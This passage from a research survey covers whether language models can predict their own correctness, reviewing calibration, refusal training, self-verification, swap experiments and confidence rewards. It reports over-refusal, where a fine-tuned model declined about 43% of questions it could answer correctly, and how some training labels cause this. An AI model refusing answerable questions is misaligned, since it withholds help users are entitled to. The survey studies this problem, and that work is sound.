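As with P(IK), ranking transferred better than calibration. The Llama result deserves little weight because 3.2% of 62 problems is two problems, so the AUROC depends entirely on where those two were ranked.

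Kapoor and colleagues also showed people confidence scores in a study where 181 participants took a multiple-choice exam with help from Mistral 7B Instruct. People relied more on answers with high confidence when the scores were informative, and generally ignored random scores. The scores helped the weakest participants most and had less effect on average accuracy.

### Training a model to decline

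The same labels can train a model to express uncertainty. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) had a model answer each training question once and checked its answers against the key. They then fine-tuned it on the correct answer to each question, followed by "I am sure" if the model had been right and "I am unsure" if it had been wrong. In a variant, an expression of uncertainty replaced the answer.

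In the main version of R-Tuning, "I am unsure" always follows the true answer rather than the model's own mistake. The model can't learn from this data what its mistakes look like, so it has to learn mostly from the questions. That makes R-Tuning closer to P(IK) than to a verifier, even though the model expresses its doubt after answering.

Zhang and colleagues measured average precision, which is high when a model's most confident answers are the correct ones. The gains over ordinary fine-tuning were uneven. On ParaRel, a set of factual questions, the gains were under half a point for all three model sizes in the subject areas used for training. In new subject areas, average precision rose from 64.1 to 77.3 for the 13-billion-parameter model but fell from 78.1 to 74.6 for the 7-billion-parameter model.

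They also reported accuracy on the questions the model chose to answer. A model can raise this figure by refusing more questions, so it is a poor measure of how many refused questions the model would have answered correctly.

Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*. They sampled ten answers to each trivia question from Llama-2-7b-chat and marked the question as known only if all ten were right. They then trained the model to answer known questions correctly and to give a fixed refusal to the others. About 45% of the test questions counted as known.

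After fine-tuning, the model refused 65% of the test questions and got about 83% of the rest right. But it refused about 43% of the questions marked as known, which were those the original model had answered correctly ten times out of ten. Those refusals made up 19.24% of all test questions.

The actual loss is greater than this suggests, because a question that the model answers correctly nine times out of ten counts as unknown, so refusing it counts as a success.

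| Method | Correct answers | Refusals of questions marked unknown | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to admit ignorance, no training | 37.4% | 29.6% | 66.9% |
| Fine-tuning | 28.6% | 46.2% | 74.8% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 39.3% | 38.6% | 77.9% |

DPO recovered most of the lost answers because its training pairs also penalize needless refusals. For a known question, the model learns to prefer the correct answer to a refusal, and for an unknown one, it learns to prefer a refusal to its own wrong answer. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the total was lower with DPO than with fine-tuning alone (66.5% versus 69.9%) because the DPO model attempted more questions that it couldn't answer.

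Larger models did better. With fine-tuning alone, the 70-billion-parameter version wrongly refused 10.8% of the questions, although more questions were labeled as known for that model. Cheng and colleagues also trained a model on labels from all ten possible thresholds and included the threshold in the instruction, so that a user could make the model more or less cautious without retraining it.

The threshold causes some of the needless refusals. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024) points out that questions which look alike to the model can receive opposite targets, one an answer and the other "I don't know". The model then learns to refuse questions it could answer. Chance produces many of these conflicts. Under the rule of Cheng and colleagues, a question with a true pass rate of 0.95 has about a 60% chance of getting ten right answers in a row, so two such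 questions will get different targets almost half the time. R-Tuning makes only one attempt per question, so questions with a pass rate of 0.5 get their targets at random.

*Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) measures more directly how many correct answers are lost to refusals. It gets answers to the refused questions through a second round of prompts that instruct the model always to answer. A grader can then count how many of those answers are correct, without deciding beforehand what the model knows.

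Retrieved documents also change which questions a model can answer. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) therefore assigns refusals based on which questions the model can answer with retrieval. Targets based on its answers without retrieval would teach it to refuse even when the documents contained the answer.

The order in which models learn different kinds of refusal can also affect their other abilities. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) trained models to refuse both harmful requests and questions beyond their knowledge. Models that learned the safety refusals first lost much of their general ability and gave fewer correct answers to factual questions. Models that learned the knowledge refusals first learned both kinds and kept most of their general ability.

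### Training a model to check its own answers

A verifier is usually a separate model, or at least a separate set of weights. If the answering model learns to judge its own answers, it may also become better at solving problems. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Qwen2.5 models, using the same kind of outcome labels as the supervised work but training by reinforcement learning. The model read a problem and one of its own solutions, reasoned about the solution, and earned a reward if its verdict matched the label, but received no reward for solving problems.

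They compared these models with others trained for the same number of steps with a reward for correct solutions. The table gives averages over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Parameters | Accuracy, trained to solve | Accuracy, trained to verify | Tokens per answer, trained to solve | Tokens per answer, trained to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2% | 21.7% | 1,604 | 1,227 |
| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% | 3,273 | 1,936 |
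| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% | 4,458 | 1,152 |

On average, accuracy was about the same and the answers were much shorter, but accuracy differed widely on some benchmarks. The 7-billion-parameter verifier did better on MATH500 (74.7% against 70.9%) but much worse on the 2025 problems from AIME, a difficult high-school competition (11.7% against 18.1%).

Neither kind of training improved the smallest model much. With majority voting, the original model scored 52.2% on MATH500, the one trained to solve scored 54.2%, and the one trained to verify scored 55.2%. Because training to solve added only two points, matching it by training to verify is less impressive.

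Chen and colleagues attribute the shorter answers to better checking, in which the model detects likely mistakes as they occur and skips pointless rechecking. As evidence, they report that models trained in verification recovered more often when given partial solutions with planted errors. Rewards for correct solutions may also tend to lengthen reasoning, in which case part of the gap would come from the other model's answers getting longer.

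The models also judged solutions written by a different model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Verification training raised the smallest model's accuracy on these solutions from 45.6% to 62.3%. It raised the largest model's accuracy from 64.5% to 69.5%, but training to solve raised it almost as much, to 68.8%. The result for the largest model fits poorly with the paper's claim that learning to solve doesn't improve a model's ability to verify, which may hold mainly for smaller models.

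Checking its own answers also helped the smallest model a little when it voted among several of them. Its score on the 2025 AIME problems rose from 3.3% to 6.7%, which is one more correct answer out of 30. Alternating between the two kinds of training gave the best overall results, with the largest model scoring 40.3%, compared with 38.9% when trained on solutions alone.

These verdicts aren't probabilities of success. Each training batch contained equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, and Chen and colleagues left out problems that the model always failed. A model trained this way learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones when both are equally common, so anyone who wants calibrated estimates would have to adjust for the real success rate.

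In VeriThinker (2025), Chen and colleagues describe training models by imitation to judge solutions written by other models. This training too shortened the models' own answers, sometimes with a slight loss of accuracy.

### Difficulty as an alternative explanation

These experiments leave little doubt that models can learn to predict outcome labels, but it is harder to tell whether a predictor has learned about the answering model or about the questions.

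A simple check is to measure how well obvious features of the question predict success. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) trained a linear probe on a model's activations just before it started writing a program. The probe predicted whether the program would pass its tests with an AUROC of 0.881, compared with 0.657 for prompt length alone. The paper also removed the part of the activations that varied linearly with prompt length, to keep the probe from using length. But length is a crude measure of difficulty, and an experienced programmer could probably also beat 0.657 by reading the task, without knowing anything about the model.

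Evidence from transfer between datasets has the same weakness. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained probes on trivia and found that the probes predicted success on other sets of factual questions better than the models' stated confidence did. The probes' scores also tended to be low when a model responded "I don't know". They conclude that the probes detect something deeper than the quirks of one dataset. But the probes could be detecting how obscure a fact is, which makes questions hard in every dataset and for every model.

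*LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) found that probes predicted human difficulty ratings of competition mathematics problems with a correlation of 0.88. For GSM8K, where the ratings came from language models' attempts, the correlation was 0.58. The problems differed as well as the ratings, so the gap could have several causes.

Lugoloobi and colleagues removed that confound by predicting both human difficulty and the model's own pass rate from the same activations on the same competition problems. Human difficulty was again easier to predict. When they set GPT-OSS to reason for longer, predictions of its success got worse, and its success correlated less with human difficulty. A probe that reads the activations before the answer seems to estimate general difficulty well but this particular model's success less well, especially if the model does much of its reasoning afterwards.

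The start of an answer adds some information about whether it will succeed. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studied Ouro, a model that passes text through the same layers several times. After 48 tokens of reasoning, a probe on its activations predicted the outcome with an AUROC of 0.758, counting only attempts that hadn't yet stated an answer. Only 45 of those 412 attempts were wrong, so the figure is imprecise. Across different questions, surface features predicted success about as well as the activations did. The activations still helped somewhat to tell right from wrong attempts at the same question, where difficulty can't explain the difference.

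Kapoor and colleagues tested how well predictors that read the whole answer could perform by learning from the questions alone. They kept the questions and labels in the training data but replaced every answer with an incorrect one, so the predictor could learn only which questions tended to have which label. It did about as well as the small network trained on the original answers and unchanged activations. The full method with the original answers did significantly better. So a good part of the performance comes from patterns in the questions, and some of the rest from the match between question and answer.

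Even that remainder may not be self-knowledge. A predictor that has learned that Canberra is the capital of Australia can mark "Sydney" as wrong regardless of which model wrote it. One model's record isn't enough to distinguish self-knowledge from knowledge of the subject, because most of the questions it fails are ones other models fail too. Distinguishing them requires questions that one model answers correctly and another doesn't. When Kadavath and colleagues compared two models on such questions, each predicted only a slightly higher chance of success on the ones it could answer itself.

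## Swap experiments: whether a model predicts itself better than another model can

In a swap experiment, researchers train models A and B on the same record of A's graded answers to predict A's successes, then train both on B's record to predict B's. If a model has private access to its own knowledge, it should predict its own successes better than the other model does. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) sets the same test, in which a model with such access should outperform another model that has the same outside information.

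Each model has to predict both models' records, because one model may be the better predictor overall. Suppose A predicts its own record with an AUROC of 0.80 and B predicts A's record with 0.76. On B's record, A reaches 0.78 and B reaches 0.76. A leads by 0.04 on its own record and B trails by 0.02 on its own, so the average self-advantage is 0.01. Averaging cancels A's greater overall skill if that skill raises its AUROC by the same amount on both records.

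### Two models trained on different text

Kadavath and colleagues ran an early version of the test on two 12-billion-parameter models with the same architecture. Model A was trained on four repetitions of a high-quality dataset, and model B on a single copy of it mixed with a larger, lower-quality set of web text. Both models could answer many of the same trivia questions, but only A got 650 of the test questions right, and only B got another 826 right.

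After training on its own record, A gave an average success probability of 0.463 to the questions only A could answer and 0.408 to those only B could answer. B, trained on its own record, gave 0.477 to the questions only B could answer and 0.409 to those only A could answer. These differences of about 0.06 don't isolate the effect of private access, because the two predictors differed in their training records as well as their starting models. A's predictor could have learned from A's record which subjects A tended to answer correctly.

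The second experiment removed that problem by training both models on both records. A and B did almost equally well at predicting A's record (AUROC 0.8633 for A and 0.8631 for B), but B did better than A on B's record (0.8717 against 0.8460). Averaged over the two records, a model's advantage in predicting itself was 0.013. Kadavath and colleagues called the results mixed but encouraging, and found much the same on only the questions where the models differed.

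### Larger models, with and without the answer

Xiao and colleagues repeated the crossed training with Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B on MMLU. These models have the same number of layers and the same width, so low-rank adapters should work about equally well in both. When the predictors saw only the question, Llama predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%.

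Xiao and colleagues take this near-tie as evidence that models have little knowledge of their own correctness. But Llama answered 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so a predictor that always output "yes" would have been about as accurate as either. AUROC is more informative because it scores such a predictor at chance. In the table, a model's lead is its AUROC on its own record minus the other model's AUROC on that record.

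| Pair of models | Response shown | First model's lead | Second model's lead | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B (12 billion parameters) | No | 0.000 | +0.026 | +0.013 |
| Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B | No | +0.031 | −0.006 | +0.013 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B | No | −0.007 | +0.025 | +0.009 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B | No | −0.032 | +0.042 | +0.005 |
| Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B | Yes | +0.054 | −0.087 | −0.017 |
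| Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B | Yes | +0.001 | −0.029 | −0.014 |

Without the response, the average is positive for every pair but never exceeds 0.013. An AUROC of about 0.75 on 3,500 examples has a standard error of roughly 0.01, so these averages could easily be due to chance. The individual leads are larger and mostly reflect which model is stronger. For instance, Qwen3-8B beat Qwen2.5-7B on both records.

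With the response shown, the averages turn negative, and Qwen2.5-72B predicted Llama's record (0.875) better than its own (0.838). Xiao and colleagues attribute Qwen's success to its greater knowledge of the subject matter. That knowledge helps less with predicting a model's own mistakes, which tend to occur where it lacks knowledge. Qwen's knowledge therefore helped more with Llama's record than with its own, which breaks the assumption behind the averaging, so the negative averages aren't evidence against private access.

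A larger model can judge a smaller model's answers more accurately than the smaller model can. After training on Gemma3-4B's answers, Gemma3-27B judged them with 83.1% accuracy, compared with 68.7% for Gemma3-4B itself.

Fine-tuning might erase private information, so Xiao and colleagues also tested five models without fine-tuning, in every combination of judge and answering model. The AUROC averaged 0.685 when a model judged itself and 0.694 when it judged another. Every model counts equally as judge and as answering model in both averages, so differences in overall strength again cancel. Qwen3-8B was the best judge of every model's answers, including its own.

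### One predictor for eight models

If a model has no special ability to predict itself, other models' records may be just as useful as its own. Xiao and colleagues trained one Qwen3-8B on the MMLU records of eight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They compared it with eight Qwen3-8B predictors, each trained on one model's records.

The combined predictor was 2.22 percentage points more accurate on average, and its AUROC was 0.041 higher (0.866 against 0.825). Both measures improved for all eight answering models. For Qwen3-8B itself, one of the eight, adding the other models' records raised the AUROC for predicting its answers from 0.835 to 0.867.

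The combined predictor had eight times as many examples as each separate one. Longer training on a single record didn't make up for this. When both kinds of predictor trained until their validation loss began to rise, the combined one still scored higher on Llama3.1-8B, at 0.912 against 0.894.

The predictor also worked on models whose records it was not trained on. For Phi-3-mini, it had an AUROC of 0.876, compared with 0.853 for a predictor trained on Phi-3-mini's own record. For Qwen3-32B, the two performed equally well. Xiao and colleagues found similar gains on Spider, a set of tasks that require writing database queries.

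These are the AUROCs for predicting Llama3.1-8B from different parts of the input:

| Input | Trained on Llama3.1-8B's record | Trained on eight records |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.735 | 0.781 |
| Question and chosen letter | 0.810 | 0.852 |
| Question and full response | 0.857 | 0.890 |

The question alone accounts for much of the performance. The answer letter adds about 0.07, which Xiao and colleagues attribute to the predictor's own knowledge of whether the answer is right. The rest of the response adds another 0.04 to 0.05, which they attribute to phrasing, such as "I believe the answer is 4" instead of "4", but the responses also contain working that a predictor could check.

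The name of the answering model mattered less. When Xiao and colleagues removed it from the combined predictor that saw the question and the letter, accuracy fell from 78.9% to 76.3%, but AUROC fell only from 0.852 to 0.847. Most of what this predictor had learned therefore applied to any of the eight models.

Predictors transferred less well to another dataset. On TriviaQA, the predictor trained on MMLU ranked Llama3.1-8B's answers as well as one trained on TriviaQA (0.896 against 0.895), but its ECE was higher (0.105 against 0.023). Fitting a simple remapping of its probabilities on 5% of the TriviaQA data reduced its ECE to 0.031 and brought its accuracy level with the other predictor's.

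A record of past answers can also help without any training. Xiao and colleagues retrieved the five most similar past questions, with their answers and verdicts, and put them in the prompt. This raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy at predicting Gemma3-27B from 80.7% to 83.3% and cut its ECE from 0.166 to 0.119. The smaller Qwen3-8B gained nothing from the examples. Retrieval also took about 2.6 seconds per prediction, against 0.125 for the trained predictor, and had a lower AUROC (0.796 against 0.865).

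Another model can also use a model's recorded history to predict its behavior. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) gave models their own measured history and had them predict how they would behave on new tests. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.19 with their actual behavior. Claude Sonnet 4, given the same histories, reached 0.28. Sonnet may have done better because it is a stronger predictor in general, but the models also did no better with their own history than with another model's.

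The combined predictor's better ranking also let a system answer more questions. At the 5% error limit, it allowed 10.8% more coverage than a predictor trained on one model's record.

### Questions on which the models disagree

In reply to Xiao and colleagues, *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model can have private knowledge of whether it will succeed even when another model predicts its success equally well on an ordinary test set. The paper's three main models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, agreed in success or failure on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems. So even if Llama's activations reveal only whether Llama will succeed, a probe that reads them will still predict Qwen correctly on most questions.

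Each probe was trained on activations recorded at the end of the question, before any answer. For each answering model, one probe read that model's own activations and others read those of different models, all with the same outcome labels. On the full test sets, only Gemma's success on factual questions was predicted consistently better from its own activations than from other models', by about 0.02 in AUROC. Gemma's activations were also usually the best outside source for predicting the other models, so this advantage may have arisen because its activations were better predictors in general.

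They then kept the trained probes but tested them only on questions where one model succeeded and the other failed. In all nine comparisons across three factual datasets, each model's own activations now predicted its success better than another model's did. There was no such advantage in mathematics. When they added the larger Qwen-3-32B, both as an answering model and as a competing source of activations, the advantage was significant in nine of twelve factual comparisons.

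The effect is small. With the larger model included, the factual advantages averaged over layers ranged from zero to 0.034. The published figures also imply that the models' own probes had AUROCs of about 0.49 to 0.57 on the disputed TriviaQA questions, which is close to guessing. At the best layer, the AUROCs were about 0.53 to 0.61.

Part of the advantage also comes from how the questions were selected. An outside probe that partly tracks the outside model's success will be biased toward the wrong prediction on these questions, because that model succeeds exactly where the answering model fails. The result is still evidence that activations contain information specific to each model. But a developer can't use the size of the gap on disputed questions to estimate how much the answering model's own activations would help on ordinary ones, where the measured benefit was close to zero.

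A plausible explanation for the difference between facts and mathematics is that whether a model remembers an obscure fact depends on its particular training, whereas the difficulty of a mathematics problem depends more on the problem itself. In the factual tasks, the self-advantage was near zero in the early layers and appeared from roughly layer 10 to 15 onward, which fits the idea that it comes from retrieving stored facts. Ashuach and colleagues also found that using only the names and nouns in factual questions preserved a substantial part of the predictive performance, so a good deal of the signal is familiarity with the topic.

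### Models that predict their own behaviour

The strongest evidence for privileged access comes from a different prediction task. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict properties of their own answers, such as the second character or whether a number would be even, without first writing the answer. The researchers fine-tuned each model on about 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and fine-tuned other models on the same kind and number of examples of that model's behaviour.

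On new tasks, Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself with 48.5% accuracy, compared with 31.8% for GPT-4o predicting Llama. GPT-4o predicted itself with 49.4% accuracy, compared with 36.6% for Llama predicting GPT-4o. The average advantage is about 15 percentage points, and a difference in strength between the models can't explain it because each predicted itself better than the other did. GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama stopped improving after about 10,000 examples.

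They also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no questions about its own behaviour in that data. Its predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

So this experiment does include equally trained outsiders, and the model's advantage in predicting itself is large. But predicting an answer is different from predicting whether it is correct. Binder and colleagues suggest that the model works out its answer internally and then reads off the required property. A model that has worked out "Sydney" as its answer can report that the second letter is "y", but this doesn't help it judge whether Sydney is the capital of Australia. How strongly it favours "Sydney" over other answers could still help, and Binder and colleagues propose that models could use this to predict their own correctness.

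If that is the mechanism, it should fail when the answer is too long to work out in advance. Binder and colleagues found that when models predicted properties of long outputs, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write, they did no better than always guessing the most common outcome. This would also fit the finding that models have no self-advantage in mathematics, where the answer often follows many steps of working. Llama also had no advantage on a simpler task, predicting whether it would give in to a hint or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" Its predictions were 74.5% accurate, while GPT-4o's predictions of Llama were 76.5% accurate.

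Another possible explanation is that a model predicts similar models well, and it is more similar to itself than to any other model. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) criticises Binder and colleagues on this point and controls for the similarity of the two models' internal predictions. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews the dispute and accepts that models predict themselves better than they predict others. It attributes this advantage to a model's access to its own learned abstractions, without any awareness of how it processes information.

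The explanation for any advantage a model has in predicting itself matters mainly when choosing a model to predict success. If the predictor only needs to be similar to the answering model, a smaller model from the same family might do as well as the answering model itself.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) provides some further support for privileged access. It found that a model's explanation of its answer helped predict its behaviour more than an explanation from a model of another family that had given the same answer. But the outside models weren't trained on the first model's record, so the result doesn't show how well an equally trained outside model could do.

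An outside predictor may not need to be a language model to do as well as the model itself. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) re-examined experiments in which models predicted labels derived from their own activations. In one, Llama 3 70B predicted, on a three-level scale, how strongly it held a stored fact when the prompt contradicted that fact. It was right 46% of the time, while a simple classifier that received only the initial representations of two names was right 50% of the time.

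### Probes compared with outside readers

Many studies show that probes can predict a model's success from its activations, but most don't train another model on the same labels for comparison. For example, *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* compares its probe only with prompt length.

In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) used a probe to read Gemma 3 27B's activations just after it answered a trivia question. Among wrong answers that the model later changed, the probe predicted whether the new answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.614. The model's word probabilities and stated confidence predicted this no better than chance. This is good evidence that the activations contain information missing from the model's stated confidence. But another model might have made the same prediction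 by recognising which questions were easy enough to get right on a second attempt.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, which studies the looped model Ouro, trained other models to compare with its probe. They were given the same prompt and first 48 tokens of reasoning as the probe, and trained on the same outcome labels. DeBERTa, a fine-tuned text classifier, reached an AUROC of 0.770 and the probe reached 0.758, a difference well within the margin of error. A fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B reached only 0.552. If it had been the only comparison, the probe would have seemed to have information that other models lacked.

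The tie between DeBERTa and the probe disappeared when the labeling changed. Some responses state more than one final answer, and when the label came from the first instead of the last, DeBERTa's AUROC fell to 0.523 while the probe's rose to 0.777. On a new set of 1,164 questions, also labeled by the first answer, DeBERTa again did about as well as the probe.

The new set also allowed comparisons between right and wrong attempts at the same question. The probe scored the right attempt higher in 74% of the 73 pairs, and a simple word-frequency classifier did so in 75%. Both mostly picked out attempts that would state a wrong answer early. The probe was right in 76% of pairs when the wrong answer came first, but in only 52% otherwise. The probe's signal is real, but much of it is visible in the text. The same comparison was inconclusive on GSM8K and on a second version of Ouro.

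*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) also found that text features did well. In ordinary text generation, ten features of the visible answer matched or beat probes on activations. The paper also found that rough rules for marking answers right or wrong can create an apparent signal in the activations. This signal can persist in transfer tests, so passing them doesn't prove that a probe detects the model's private knowledge.

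Models can also detect false statements in text that another model wrote. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), probes applied to another model's text usually came within 0.02 to 0.04 AUROC of their performance on their own model's text. *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) tested detectors that locate where a false statement begins. One type of detector scored 0.242 using a smaller outside model's activations, while the best detector using activations from Mistral, the model that wrote the text, scored 0.221. Simpler detectors did slightly better with Mistral's own activations, so the result depended on the type of detector as well as on which model's activations it used.

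### How strength and similarity affect a swap

A swap can measure how much worse the predictions would be if a developer used another model as the predictor. On ordinary question-answering sets the difference appears to be close to zero, and a stronger model that reads the answers will often predict better. This doesn't show that models have no private knowledge, because a test can't reveal much about what only one model knows if the models agree on most of the questions.

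Differences in strength can bias a one-way comparison in either direction. A weak answering model may have useful private information and still predict its own success less accurately than an outsider that is better at the subject. A strong one may outpredict every outsider without any private information, as Gemma's lead on the full factual sets suggests. Running the swap both ways corrects for this when the predictors are given only the question. When they are also given the answer, the correction can fail, because the ability to answer correctly helps most in spotting a weaker model's mistakes.

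A more decisive experiment would use models of nearly equal accuracy that know different facts, like the two 12-billion-parameter models, and add a third model closely related to one of them. If the third model predicted the related model's successes as well as that model itself did, similarity would be enough to explain the self-advantage. If the related model still predicted its own successes better on disputed questions, the case for private access would be much stronger.

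## Reinforcement learning experiments with stated confidence

Reinforcement learning can change a model's answers along with its predictions, whereas in the swap experiments researchers trained different predictors on a fixed set of recorded answers.

### One training step

Most of these experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several responses to the same question. Each step works as follows.

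1. The model writes several responses, each with reasoning, an answer and a confidence. Damani and colleagues sampled 32 per question and had the model discuss what might be wrong with its answer before stating a confidence.
2. The checker marks each answer right or wrong.
3. The reward formula turns the mark and the confidence into one number.
4. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each reward. It then makes the text of above-average responses more likely and the text of below-average responses less likely.
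5. The updated model writes the responses to the next batch of questions.

Suppose a model gives two right answers with confidences of 0.9 and 0.5, and two wrong ones with confidences of 0.9 and 0.2. Under the combined reward, *z* − (*c* − *z*)², the rewards are 0.99, 0.75, −0.81 and −0.04, with an average of 0.22. Relative to that average, training favors both right answers and discourages the wrong answer with high confidence about four times as strongly as the one with low confidence. But one number applies to the whole response, so training also discourages the low confidence stated with the second wrong answer, even though it was appropriate.

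### The combined reward compared with a separate predictor

Damani and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B in two separate runs. The first used 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. The researchers removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, which often left the answer uncertain. The second run used 15,000 mathematics problems, all with numerical answers because these are easy to check reliably.

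For comparison, the researchers trained the same base model with a reward for correctness alone. They also trained another copy of Qwen2.5-7B as a separate predictor, using that model's graded solutions. They tested the models from the HotpotQA run on six unfamiliar datasets and those from the mathematics run on five.

| Training data and method | Accuracy, familiar | ECE, familiar | AUROC, familiar | Accuracy, unfamiliar | ECE, unfamiliar | AUROC, unfamiliar |
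|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| HotpotQA: correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA: correctness reward and separate predictor | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| HotpotQA: combined reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Mathematics: before training | 56.1% | 0.39 | 0.56 | 47.8% | 0.45 | 0.53 |
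| Mathematics: correctness reward | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 | 52.5% | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics: correctness reward and separate predictor | 72.9% | 0.10 | 0.78 | 52.5% | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| Mathematics: combined reward | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 | 50.9% | 0.25 | 0.60 |

When trained with the correctness reward alone, the HotpotQA model gave nearly every answer a confidence above 0.9, so its confidence was almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. The combined reward corrected much of this problem and lowered accuracy on familiar questions by less than one percentage point.

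On familiar mathematics problems, the combined reward and the separate predictor had the same ECE, but the separate predictor ranked answers much better. The combined reward did better on unfamiliar tasks. Damani and colleagues suggest that it may transfer better because the model reasons about its doubts, has to keep adjusting its confidence as its answers improve, or uses the same internal representations for answering and predicting.

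Two comparisons tested part of the first explanation. Asking the correctness-trained model to analyze its uncertainty lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. For the model trained with the combined reward, leaving out the analysis raised ECE from 0.03 to 0.09 and shortened responses from 249 tokens to 113. Most of the improvement in calibration therefore came from the reward.

The averages for unfamiliar tasks hide large calibration errors in both directions. On CommonsenseQA, which has easy multiple-choice questions, the HotpotQA model was right 91% of the time but underconfident, with an ECE of 0.30. On SimpleQA, which has obscure factual questions, it was right 12% of the time and overconfident, with an ECE of 0.34. The correctness-trained model had an ECE of 0.09 on CommonsenseQA because its constant high confidence happened to suit an easy test.

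Results with two other models were similar, though ranking on HotpotQA improved less. The combined reward lowered ECE from 0.38 to 0.09 for OLMo-2-7B and from 0.36 to 0.23 for Qwen3-8B. AUROC reached only 0.58 for both models.

For mathematics, the model's analyses of its own solutions were often generic. Before reinforcement learning, Damani and colleagues therefore fine-tuned a version on 500 examples with analyses by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model. This version's AUROC on familiar problems rose from 0.67 to 0.78, matching the separate predictor, but its accuracy on unfamiliar tasks fell from 50.9% to 43.8%. The drop was partly because the model would find the right answer and then write an unrelated number in the answer field. A one-line warning in the prompt raised accuracy to 49.8%.

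### Confidences that bunch on a few values

A model can learn only from the confidences it states. Wang and colleagues sampled ten responses per question from three models and found that fewer than 5% of the stated confidences were below 0.5, and that wrong answers also got high values. If a model states 0.95 in 99% of its responses, it rarely tries 0.4 and gets little evidence that 0.4 would earn more reward. Wang and colleagues proved that when one value dominates, the update to the model's preferences among confidence values shrinks in proportion as the other values become rarer.

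As Qwen3-8B trained with the combined reward, its ECE fell but its AUROC did not rise, and it continued to use few distinct confidence values. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath than on the easier MATH-500, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. Despite this bunching, the trained model's average AUROC across eight mathematics benchmarks was 0.82, compared with 0.72 before training.

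Their remedy is the supervised stage with mixed targets, which teaches the model to use the whole range before reinforcement learning begins. With the combined reward, this stage lowered ECE on the mathematics benchmarks from 0.14 to 0.09 and raised AUROC from 0.82 to 0.86. On eight other datasets, ECE fell from 0.31 to 0.18, while AUROC rose only from 0.69 to 0.71. The stage also improved both measures for all four other reward methods they tried, without reducing accuracy on average.

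Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, replaced the written percentage with two special tokens added to the model's vocabulary, one for high confidence and one for low. The confidence is the probability of the "high" token divided by the combined probability of both. It can take any value between 0 and 1 and, unlike a written percentage, doesn't vary with random sampling of the number. Training can also move it directly toward a target, even if the model never samples a better value. The target is the average of the pass rate and the outcome, as in Wang and colleagues' work, but the pass rate comes from the current group of responses.

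The method, called CREDO, also gives more weight to answers whose outcome differed sharply from the model's confidence. These are the results for Qwen3-8B on seven sets of mathematics problems, with one training run per method.

| Training and source of the confidence | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness reward, written number | 71.7% | 0.174 | 0.820 |
| Correctness reward, average over digit probabilities | 71.7% | 0.170 | 0.886 |
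| Combined reward, written number | 68.2% | 0.167 | 0.837 |
| Correctness reward, trained output head | 70.2% | 0.106 | 0.902 |
| CREDO | 75.3% | 0.094 | 0.933 |

The first two rows describe the same trained model. The first uses the number the model wrote, and the second uses the average of all the digits it might have written, weighted by their probabilities. The model therefore had more information about its likely success than its written confidence conveyed, although no one had rewarded it for stating a confidence.

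The output head is an ordinary success predictor trained on outcome labels. It did better than the combined reward on both measures, so a developer who needs a good probability may not have to reward stated confidence. CREDO's further lead in accuracy depended partly on its extra weighting, without which its accuracy fell from 75.3% to 72.1%.

Bunching also limits how a system can use the confidences. In programming tests, Fan and colleagues found that one method gave half of all answers its highest confidence value. A system using that method couldn't return only the safest quarter of its answers, because it couldn't rank answers with the same confidence.

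### Other targets for the confidence

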